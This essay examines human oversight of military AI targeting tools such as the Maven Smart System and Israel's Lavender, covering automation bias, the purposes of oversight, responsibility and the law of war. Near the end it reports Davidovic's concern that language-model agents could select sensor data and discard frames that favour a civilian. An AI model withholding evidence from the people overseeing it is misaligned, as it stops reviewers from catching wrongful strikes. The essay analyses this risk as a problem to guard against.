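# Human oversight of military AI decision support: what law and ethics require, and who answers for the result

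## What are military AI decision support systems, and what counts as human oversight of them?

A military AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse data and give people information, options or recommendations, but leaves the decision to them. Armed forces use such software for supply, maintenance and war games. Its most contentious use is targeting, where it helps staff find people, objects and places to attack, choose weapons, and judge the results. A target nomination is a proposal, subject to human review, to attack a particular person, object or place. American and Israeli officials insist that a person makes the decision to strike. What that person must do to decide lawfully and ethically, and who answers for the decision if the recommendation was wrong, depends first on what the software does and where people can check it.

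Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date the first decision support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. A conventional program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same inputs always give the same answer. AI systems instead extract statistical patterns from large bodies of data, often in ways their users cannot follow. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort these systems into three overlapping types: some organise and present data, some predict (for example, whether a person's contacts suggest membership of an armed group), and some recommend a course of action. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps, and they think that in many cases the software diminishes the human role.

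### Where decision support ends and autonomous weapons begin

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. It differs from decision support in who makes the final choice about a particular target. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare where the two technologies are used in a four-phase targeting cycle: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the effects. Autonomous weapons act only while the mission is being carried out. Decision support can be used in any phase, though Blanchard and Bruun consider its use in setting goals still more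 an aspiration than a reality.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it. When decision support software makes the same error, a person must first believe the output and then act on it. The chance of a wrongful attack is therefore the chance that the software nominates a wrong target multiplied by the chance that reviewers accept it. Suppose 5 in every 100 nominations are false. If reviewers catch half of those, 2 or 3 lead to wrongful attacks. If they catch none, all 5 do, as with an autonomous weapon that has the same error rate. In that case, review only delays the attacks, even though the reviewers have the legal power to refuse them.

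Routine approval can blur the line in this way. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, raises the share of errors that reviewers miss. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House fears approval could become "a mere formality". Experiments and field evidence are needed to establish how often reviewers catch errors, which varies with the task and the time they have.

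Whether a system is decision support or an autonomous weapon also depends on its settings, so the same equipment can switch between the two. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, the operator must act before the Patriot engages a target it has detected; in "auto-fire" mode, it engages without the operator. Military writers describe the first arrangement as having a human "in the loop", because nothing happens until the person acts. With a human "on the loop", the machine proceeds unless the person steps in to stop it.

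Even a person in the loop may have little left to decide. A Palantir representative described to the defence publication Janes an automated strike in which the pilot would only need to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot would formally make the final choice, but might not know enough to refuse. Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that being in or on the loop guarantees nothing about the quality of a person's involvement. Diplomats and scholars use the phrase "meaningful human control" for involvement that is more than a formality, but they disagree about what it requires.

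### One nomination in the Maven Smart System

The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, the US military's platform for combining intelligence and managing targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests and the data company Palantir took its place. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, including the algorithms that detect objects in images, while the Maven Smart System is the platform on which staff see those detections alongside other information. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) treats the two as separate innovations. The distinction matters for oversight because a false target can come from an algorithm that mislabels a picture or from an old database entry that the platform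 displays correctly.

Military staff do a good deal of work before a possible target appears on anyone's screen. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) includes an account of this planning process by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools.

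**Data.** Maven then gathers data relevant to the lorry: satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents, and the positions of friendly forces. The deployment at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The explainer is based partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, described the platform to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay".

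**Detection.** A computer-vision model, trained to recognise objects in images, labels the lorry as a possible missile launcher, and a yellow box appears around it. Blue boxes mark no-strike zones. Analysts are still responsible for checking the labels.

**Nomination and ranking.** If an analyst accepts the label, the lorry can join other nominations in the targeting workflow. *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile opinion piece in Truthdig, quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showing an audience how this is done: "left click, right click, left click". Klare reports that commanders can use the system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and to rank them by strategic importance.

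**Weapon pairing.** An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike, comparing their distance, fuel and time to reach the target. In the process Joshi describes, a specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions.

**Review and approval.** A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strikes under consideration. A planning directorate turns the database into a war plan, and the operations staff turn the plan into orders for particular units. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One. The attackers' duty under the law of war to take steps to verify that the lorry is a launcher also applies at this stage.

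**Strike and damage assessment.** A user can send the strike order from the same interface and watch the result through drone or satellite feeds. The software can then process damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

The Pentagon's demonstrations show one user moving from detection to strike order on one screen, which Stanley presents as the great advance over the "eight or nine systems" that came before. Joshi instead describes several offices, each with its own expertise and its own chance to object. Both accounts can be accurate if the software simply carries the file from office to office, but each office can add less as the file moves faster. Defense One concludes that in Iran targets were produced faster than staff could validate them. It bases this inference chiefly on the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war.

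CSIS is more confident, and says that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". As evidence, it cites the output of a US Army corps that used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024. With roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison doesn't measure how many bad targets either cell let through, and some of the staff no longer involved might have caught errors such as the misidentification of a length of pipe on a lorry.

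### What the language models do

Since late 2024 the platform has also included a large language model, an AI system that is trained on very broad collections of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Maven's users accessed the model, Anthropic's Claude, through a layer of Palantir software. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action, and find patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous intelligence official credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, beyond the tenfold gain from computer vision. Both statements come from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and neither is a measurement that outsiders can check.

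Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. Defense One calls it an add-on that does not directly recommend targets and mainly helps other modules work together. Klare gives the combined system a larger role, saying commanders use it to generate and rank target lists. Some of the disagreement may be over what counts as recommending a target. If an officer types a request for every missile battery in a province and receives a ranked list, other components may have detected and ranked the batteries, but the language model has still shaped what the officer sees and in what order.

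A dispute with the Pentagon disrupted Anthropic's role in Maven in 2026. The company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk", which obliges defence vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, would enter Maven. Changing models also affects oversight, because staff who have learned where one model tends to go wrong have to learn this again for the next.

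### How widely armies use these systems

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. CSIS calls that ten times what was possible before the system existed. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley put the total struck with Maven's help at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These counts do not separate targets that AI first detected from those on lists that people had drawn up in the years before the war.

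The number of Maven users has grown just as fast, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, by the Pentagon's count. Every US regional command has the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO acquired a version in 2025, and Poland signed a contract for its own in November 2026 (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026).

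Israel's two best-known systems are the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which concerns people. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirmed in 2023 that they were using the Gospel to produce targets quickly, and said that an analyst checks its recommendations. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender rated residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it had at one stage marked some 37,000 of them as suspects. The IDF accept that Lavender exists but reject this description. They say that it is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts must verify each target independently. A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly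 uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a chosen person arrives at a particular place.

So the dispute over Lavender is about how the people who received its output treated it. A score is intelligence if an analyst treats it as one clue among many, but it becomes a nomination, and perhaps in effect a decision, if the analyst treats it as settling the matter. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened. Nadibaidze and colleagues, who reviewed the American, Israeli and Ukrainian cases, caution that they could not verify the accounts independently.

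Ukraine is more open about some of its tools. Its defence ministry promotes Delta, a system that puts drone video, satellite images and reports from troops on a shared map. According to press reports, Ukraine also has Palantir's MetaConstellation, which applies AI to satellite, radar and social media data and can alert users when conditions they have set are met. The American company Clearview AI has offered Ukraine facial recognition that it says is based on 2 billion images from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues consider the reliability of Clearview's system unclear and complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny.

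### The stages at which people can oversee a system

Human oversight means the checks that people carry out on an AI system and its outputs, from design and purchase to use and later review. Before an officer decides whether to approve a strike on the lorry, other people have already determined much of what that officer can know about it, though public debate tends to focus on the officer.

Engineers settle some questions of human oversight at the design stage, when they decide which kinds of object the model can label, whether the screen shows how uncertain a label is, and whether a no-strike entry blocks a nomination or only colours a box blue on the screen. Blanchard and Bruun note that choices about general types of target can also shift to this stage, long before anyone considers a particular target.

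Militaries can also influence these systems as buyers. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, says that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them", as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. How an army classifies a system also matters, because weapons face stricter testing and stricter rules for their use. Palantir officials maintain that clicking a button to send coordinates to a fighter jet does not amount to releasing a weapon. But when Manson asked the US Army general Christopher Donahue whether Maven was a weapons system, he answered "Oh, absolutely", according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya.

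At deployment, commanders decide where and for which tasks to use the system, what training its users get, and who may approve what. The same algorithms can operate under very different conditions. Shabibi reports that Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, and that the officer who led its integration there later described the country as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time.

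The next stage is the individual decision, when a reviewer can look at other evidence, ask for another drone pass, or say no. This stage matters so much because it is the only one at which anyone examines this particular lorry before the strike.

Review after the strike is the stage armies can most easily neglect, and Lewis places the biggest risk there, in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software picked out a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, according to Shabibi. A person was in the loop, but without a published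 review, nobody outside the military can judge whether the commander had good grounds for the attack or whether the software has since improved.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Suppose the lorry was carrying irrigation pipe, and the strike killed its driver. An analyst had confirmed the label, a commander had approved the attack, and the supplier knew its model confused pipes with rockets but had not told the army.

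People are responsible for the death if it is rightly attributed to them, in law or in morals. The supplier may share responsibility for staying silent, the analyst for being hasty and the commander for being too trusting. Accountability is the obligation to explain a decision to someone entitled to judge it, and to face the consequences. The commander may have to give an inquiry a full explanation and still be found blameless. Liability is narrower, because it is a legal duty to bear a penalty or pay compensation. A criminal court might convict someone who acted recklessly, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The state might owe reparation to the driver's family even if no individual had committed a crime.

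In more troubling cases, one of the three can be present without another. The supplier's engineers might bear much of the moral responsibility and never have to explain themselves to anyone. Or everyone in the chain might have acted reasonably on what they knew. Someone ought then to answer for a man's death, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether AI creates such gaps or only makes it harder to find the people who should answer.

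## What is human oversight supposed to achieve?

An officer who reviews a target nomination might be there to catch mistakes, to answer for them, or to reassure the public that a human is in charge. An arrangement that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that people who call for human control commonly fail to say what it is for. Until they say, nobody can sensibly decide where to put a person or what to tell them. The same problem occurs outside the military. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of medical writing, counts 124 passages about such control that mention no purpose. The most common stated purpose, keeping systems in line with ethical or legal norms, appears in only 23.

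Davidovic names five purposes for human oversight: safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and institutional stability. Each purpose affects what kind of explanation people need and where in a system's life they should exert control (design, procurement, use in a particular setting, or the effects on people downstream).

One of her examples is a drone attack on a person whom an algorithm has classified as a combatant, but who is carrying a carpet, not a rocket launcher. Suppose the drone films him at dusk in a market town with a long roll on his shoulder, and a reviewer has one minute to approve or reject the strike. What the reviewer should do in that minute depends on the purpose of the review.

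### Safety and precision

Most people who want a human reviewer expect the reviewer to prevent mistakes. Davidovic thinks this expectation makes sense where people do part of the task better than the machine, where the right answer depends on context that is hard to model, or where the surroundings may change unexpectedly. For example, a reviewer who knows that a town's carpet sellers pack up at dusk has context that a classifier lacks.

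She would let evidence determine the reviewer's exact role. A person might make the final decision, supervise the system, or decide only whether to use it in a given area, "whatever works more effectively". She generally places control for safety at the deployment stage, when the system is operating in a particular setting. Her test can also count against human review, because if trials showed that reviewers caught no errors, an army would have no safety reason to keep them. When a ship is defending itself against missiles or a swarm of drones, the speed that makes an automated system valuable may leave no time for a person to help.

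A reviewer needs only a modest explanation for this purpose. Davidovic says it can be enough for some users to know how a system commonly fails, so that they know when not to trust it. A warning that the classifier confuses long rolled objects with launchers in poor light would help the reviewer more than a full account of its mathematics. An officer deciding whether to send the system to a new country needs to know about its training data. If the pictures all came from a test range where nobody carried carpets, the officer could anticipate the error before the drone took off.

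### Responsibility and accountability

An army may also want a person involved so that someone can answer for the man's death. Davidovic distinguishes accountability from responsibility. Accountability sometimes requires only knowing why a system produced one result and not another, so that we can judge whether its grounds were fair or reasonable. She thinks a technical tool can sometimes meet this need, and gives the example of LIME, which explains an individual output by making many small changes to the input, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simple model to the results. With a drone image, LIME might hide one patch after another and show that the label "combatant" depended almost entirely on the roll. Responsibility requires a person, because "as it stands we can't hold machines responsible in any meaningful sense".

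This is a weaker sense of accountability than having to appear before an inquiry and explain oneself. LIME can supply material for the explanation, but a person still has to give it, and LIME's simple model only approximates what the classifier did.

Davidovic then divides responsibility further. Legal responsibility can be forward-looking, settling in advance who will be liable if something goes wrong, and she suggests corporate liability as a possible model. It can also be backward-looking, to punish or to repair the wrong. Moral responsibility can mean that a person deserves blame, is liable to defensive harm, or is liable to punitive harm. A person is liable to defensive harm if others may harm them to stop a wrongful threat for which they are responsible, and on many accounts they need not be to blame for it. A drone operator who had been honestly misled about the man with the carpet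 might be liable to defensive harm while the missile could still be stopped, but deserve no punishment afterwards. Davidovic lists these kinds without working out which arrangement suits each.

She says more specifically that the responsible person needs to know enough to form a justified belief. Without that knowledge, the person might never be justified in using the algorithm and, on some accounts of responsibility, could plead ignorance whenever it went wrong.

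A belief can take more information to justify than it seems. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of rocket launchers and mistakes only 2% of harmless loads for launchers. If 1,000 people in the town are carrying something long, and 10 of them have launchers, the classifier will flag 9 launchers and about 20 harmless loads. Fewer than a third of the people it flags are carrying launchers. A commander who knows only that the system finds 90% of launchers has no good reason to believe that this man is carrying one. The LIME picture would not help, because it shows which part of the image mattered but not how often the classifier is wrong about such images.

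#### Is an arbitrary assignment fair?

Armies have more freedom in where they put the person who is responsible than in where they put someone who must prevent errors. According to Davidovic, the placement might follow existing lines of responsibility, or "even arbitrary assignments of human control (as long as they are clear)". Arbitrary assignments are often fair and need not create scapegoats. Lifeguards can draw lots for which stretch of beach each will watch, and we can still blame one who ignores a drowning swimmer. The lottery would be unfair if one stretch were hidden behind a cliff, because its lifeguard could not see the swimmers.

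A clear assignment is therefore enough to settle who has a duty, and perhaps who pays, since strict liability requires an owner to compensate victims even if the owner wasn't at fault. But it can't by itself make anyone blameworthy. If the duty rota gives an officer the job of approving strikes, and the officer's screen shows only the word "combatant", the officer can't do the job well. Blaming that officer for the death would make them what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. Davidovic's claim is defensible if the people assigned control actually have it. She doesn't attach that condition to arbitrary assignments, though her demand for justified belief suggests it.

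### Morality and dignity

Some people would want a human being to decide even if the machine made fewer mistakes. Davidovic groups together two of their arguments, that machines lack moral reasoning and that death at the hands of a machine violates human dignity. On most accounts, she writes, dignity requires a human as the final link in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. That person must be, in a meaningful sense, the "proximate cause" of the death, so better design or a well-insured owner can't take their place. Davidovic doesn't say what explanation the person needs from the machine. Presumably it must identify the target and give the grounds for killing him, because an officer who only approves a numbered line on a list has hardly considered the target's life.

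For the argument about moral reasoning she cites Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, which makes two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that moral judgement can't be reduced to a list of rules, while machines can only follow rules. The second would apply even to a weapon that always chose the morally correct target. An agent plausibly needs mental states such as beliefs and desires to act for a reason, so a machine without them can't kill for the right reasons. The paper compares such a machine to a sociopathic soldier, who would trouble us even if he broke no rules.

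The premise about rules has become less convincing. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a commentary on a philosophy blog, had already pointed out that machine learning systems can infer their own principles from examples. It also compared a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that has no moral reasons but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would make 200 wrongful attacks and the machine 50, so anyone who prefers the soldier must think his reasons are worth 150 more wrongful attacks. Purves and colleagues treat the lack of right reasons as a strong objection, but one that a large enough moral improvement could outweigh.

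Real soldiers also kill out of hatred or for revenge, which a machine can't do, so *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that the machine is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act well. Two of the three philosophers who first raised the concern about motives later conceded part of this point. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins accept in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines.

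Skerker and colleagues base a different argument on an implicit contract between enemy soldiers. Each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked by the other side, but this permits attacks only by people who can understand duties and the value of a life. A soldier can't pass this permission on to a machine, just as an accountant whose client lets her read confidential papers may not send them to another firm. Guns and missiles don't raise this problem, because the soldier still chooses the target.

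These arguments all concern autonomous weapons. A decision support system leaves the choice to a person, so it formally satisfies them, but it does so in substance only if that person really chooses. The carpet case also shows that a dignified decision can still wrong the person targeted. The carpet seller is a civilian who has given up no right against direct attack, so the strike wrongs him whether a person or a machine selects him. A conscientious reviewer could act for the right reasons and still kill him, after studying his image, sincerely believing that he is about to fire on a patrol, and giving the order with regret.

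### Democratic engagement and consent

Human control can also mean control by the people a system affects. Davidovic's main example is software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend if released on parole. Even if the software is accurate and its error rates are equal across racial groups, prisoners may need to understand it well enough to challenge their own assessments. This kind of control requires an explanation that the affected people can use.

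Oversight can't easily serve this purpose at the moment of attack. The man in the market can't contest a label he doesn't know about, and if an army told people how to avoid the label, combatants would learn it too. He probably also has no vote in the country that bought the drone.

There is more room for it before and after the strike. Beforehand, a legislature can debate how many errors it will tolerate and what kinds of evidence the army may use to treat someone as a combatant. Afterward, the man's family could dispute the label if the army admitted that it had used software and disclosed what the label was based on. Barakat, the survivor of the 2019 American strike in Syria, never had that opportunity.

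### Institutional stability

Davidovic writes that sometimes the only benefit of human control is its appearance. A self-driving car might keep a backup driver who makes no statistical difference to safety, because pedestrians trust the car more with someone behind the wheel. She doesn't endorse such arrangements or assess whether the reasons for them are good. She argues that an institution that wants to reassure people will design something different from one that wants fewer accidents. In the carpet case, if reassurance were the goal, an officer's signature on the strike order would be enough, and the officer would need no explanation of the classifier.

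She takes the idea from *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019), which distinguishes between whether a human is in the loop and whether one merely appears to be. Its examples include a clerk at a vehicle registration office who delivers refusals but has no power to change them. The paper also sees a case for protecting appearances. American judges, for example, must step aside if they merely seem partial, because public faith in the courts matters even when the verdict would be the same.

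They also see serious harms when people wrongly believe that a human is in charge. People may think there are more chances to have a decision overturned than there are, and voters can't properly discuss whether they want a decision automated if they don't know that it already is.

The comparison with judges does little to justify keeping military reviewers who have no real influence. The rule on stepping down requires judges to be impartial as well as look it, so looking fair doesn't excuse a biased judge. A reviewer who only seems to decide about the man in the market deceives the public about whether a person is really deciding, which is what it wants to be reassured about. If the public finds out, the army loses the trust that the reviewer was there to protect. Appearance belongs on the list because it helps explain why institutions keep people in the loop, but it can't justify a review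 that achieves nothing else.

Davidovic's later work supports this conclusion. In a summary of her 2026 paper on AI agents, she argues that requiring nominal human involvement "just gives the appearance" of safety and accountability where people can't exercise effective judgement.

### When one reviewer has to serve every purpose

Suppose the army can add only one more check on the strike and has two candidates for the job. One is a colonel at headquarters who has the authority to order attacks and signs for each one, but sees only a symbol on a map and the classifier's label. The other is a corporal who analyses the video, grew up in the region and knows how a rolled carpet sags in the middle. Assume that out of ten false labels, the colonel would stop one and the corporal six.

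Choosing the colonel means nine wrongful attacks instead of four. The colonel is the obvious person to hold responsible because he or she is senior, identifiable and on record as having approved the attack. But the colonel would be a good target for blame only in a superficial sense, because he or she lacked the information to form a justified belief.

The army could give the corporal the power to halt a strike, and make the colonel answer for whether the corporal had the time and standing to use it. This would serve both safety and responsibility, but the corporal and the colonel might each check less carefully because the other was also checking. Someone concerned with dignity would want the colonel to watch the video as well, because the colonel gives the order, but the army may not have time for that. Oversight by either of them would be enough to reassure the public.

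More capable software could remove this solution. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers agents built on large language models, which plan their own steps, use other tools and store earlier results. Such an agent could merge reports from hundreds of sensors, select which ones to rely on and send a drone for another look, without human input. If it discarded the frames in which the carpet sagged, the corporal would never see them. Davidovic compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor evidence of guilt but withholds a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings charges in good faith, but the officer has determined the outcome. She concludes that some of these agents, especially those that combine data or manage battles where lives are at stake, can't justifiably be used under current and foreseeable conditions.

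The problem is not entirely new, because commanders have always relied on a picture that their staff put together. But a colonel can question a human analyst about what was left out and hold the analyst responsible for the answer. Davidovic's argument is conceptual. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have gone in using such agents, and that there is no public evidence of one at the core of Lattice, the battle-management platform from the American company Anduril that she uses as her model.

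### What the argument leaves open

The 2023 paper is a four-page perspective piece. It reports no experiment, compares no working arrangements, and doesn't claim that its five purposes are the only ones. It also doesn't argue that human oversight makes a system lawful or ethical. The introduction says that we need meaningful human control to stop algorithms doing more harm than good, but the rest of the paper treats stating the purpose of that control as the first step in "deciding whether we need" it.

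Other writers have cited the paper for more than this. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, list it among their sources for the growing necessity of meaningful human control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* stays closer to the text, citing it for the point that the concept remains vague and contested. Davidovic came to think that stating a purpose was not enough. According to a summary by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), she also asks policymakers in a 2025 comment to specify what kind of involvement they want and what their policies govern.

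Davidovic accepts that a single demand for human control may serve several purposes, but gives no rule for ranking them when they conflict. Her remarks about where to place human control suggest a partial answer. People can catch errors only where they have the time and information to notice them, but responsibility can be assigned at many points. It therefore makes sense to put people where they prevent the most wrongful attacks and assign responsibility accordingly. Public trust should come last, since an army can earn it by serving the other purposes well.

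Dignity is the hardest of these aims to weigh. Someone who regards a human decision as an absolute requirement won't trade it for a lower error rate, and Skerker and colleagues decline to say whether objections like theirs override the benefits of fewer deaths. If the human and the machine made about the same number of mistakes, dignity would be a good reason to prefer the human. It doesn't seem a good enough reason if the human makes 150 more wrongful attacks in every 1,000. Voters and legislators should decide how many more would be acceptable, and a software supplier should not settle it by default.

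The five purposes don't include compliance with the law, although the medical review found that ethical and legal norms were the reason people gave most often. Compliance is also prominent in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where Davidovic reports that the draft under discussion calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that armies keep to the law of war. Legal duties limit how far an army can rank the purposes for itself. If the law requires an attacker to verify that the man in the market is a combatant, the army can't skip that step in favor of an arrangement that makes it easier to assign blame.

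## What does the law of war require of people who act on an AI recommendation?

The duty to verify that the man in the market is a combatant comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules on how armed forces may fight and whom they must protect. None of these rules mentions AI, and an officer has the same duties whether they find a target with Maven or through binoculars.

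The table applies the main rules to the lorry that a computer-vision model has labelled a missile launcher. The third column lists the matching rules in a 2005 study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions.

| Rule | Additional Protocol I | ICRC study | What attackers must do about the lorry |
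|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Articles 48, 51, 52 | Rules 1, 7 | Attack it only if it is a military objective |
| Doubt | Articles 50(1), 52(3) | Commentary on Rules 6, 10 | Treat the driver and the lorry as civilian if doubt remains |
| Proportionality | Articles 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Rule 14 | Hold back, even from a real launcher, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage |
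| Precautions | Article 57 | Rules 15–21 | Do everything feasible to verify that it is a launcher, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be carrying pipe |

Correctly identifying an object doesn't always settle whether it is a military objective. Under Article 52, the object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A missile launcher almost always qualifies. A bridge may qualify when an enemy column is about to cross it but not two days later, when only farmers use it, even though a classifier would recognise it as a bridge both times.

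More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. The treaty therefore did not bind any of the three main parties to the 2026 war in Iran. They were still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe they are legally obliged to. The ICRC's online casebook describes the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities as parallel to the Protocol's, in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

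The United States accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as binding, but governments have disagreed about what to do when a target's status is in doubt. Until 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. It now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Britain declared when it ratified the Protocol that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment. No government has set the acceptable level of doubt as a percentage, so if a system gives the lorry an 80% chance of being a launcher, the officer cannot tell from that figure alone whether the doubt is small enough.

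### Does the law require a human to decide?

The Protocol does not require a human in the loop. Its drafters, working in the 1970s, could assume that people would plan attacks. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), notes that IHL mainly addresses states, and that IHL experts widely assume a human decision-maker but rarely find one in the text. A new treaty could make the requirement explicit. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president were still calling for a binding agreement on autonomous and AI-guided weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Such an agreement might not cover software that leaves the choice to a person.

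The ICRC thinks existing law requires human judgement. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must assess the particular situation to carry them out, including what the enemy is doing and which civilians are nearby. They also remain accountable for their assessment. The ICRC wrote in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that "it is not the system itself that must comply with the law". Commanders may use software to inform their judgement, but the ICRC regards them as rubber-stamping its output if they attack solely because of it.

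Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, takes the opposite view. He argues that the rules in Article 57 "prescribe a particular analysis that must be completed" but leave open who or what completes it, and that future weapons might do it at least as well as people. He adds that governments' views on human involvement vary too widely to support a claim that the law already requires it. He also cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who thinks the law focuses on humans for historical reasons and that this could change.

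Jensen was writing about autonomous weapons, but the disagreement also matters for decision support. If he is right, an officer who approves a well-proven system's output without looking at the evidence might comply with Article 57, because the necessary analysis has taken place. In the ICRC's view, the officer would not comply, however good the system was.

The wording of Article 57 gives the ICRC's position only limited support. Someone who decides to trust a machine is still deciding upon an attack, so the wording establishes who has the duty but not how much of the work they may delegate. Jensen's argument, however, has little bearing on the systems that armies use now. A model that labels the lorry a launcher does not assess who lives beside the road or whether destroying the launcher would bring any advantage, so a person still has to complete the analysis. That person also needs grounds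 for believing that the model labels objects reliably.

The law judges attackers on the decision they made with the information they had. A commander who did everything feasible to check the lorry, and reasonably concluded that it was a launcher, may have acted lawfully even though it was carrying pipe. Ordering a strike without checking breaches the duty to verify, even if the lorry turns out to be a launcher. A low error rate can make it reasonable to rely on a system, but attackers must still take care over each attack.

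### What must a reasonable commander know about the system?

Lawyers judge such decisions by what a reasonable military commander would have decided. This standard draws heavily on the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge because the destruction could be justified on the facts as they had appeared to him. Later judges made the test more demanding. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had besieged Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

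This standard allows for honest mistakes and the confusion of battle, but an officer can't avoid blame by failing to ask. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, stress that it covers what a commander should have known as well as what the commander actually knew. No international court appears to have decided how this applies to AI. Just as a pilot can use an altimeter without knowing how to build one but must know when it gives false readings, a commander doesn't need to understand the mathematics behind an AI system but does need to know when its recommendations are unreliable.

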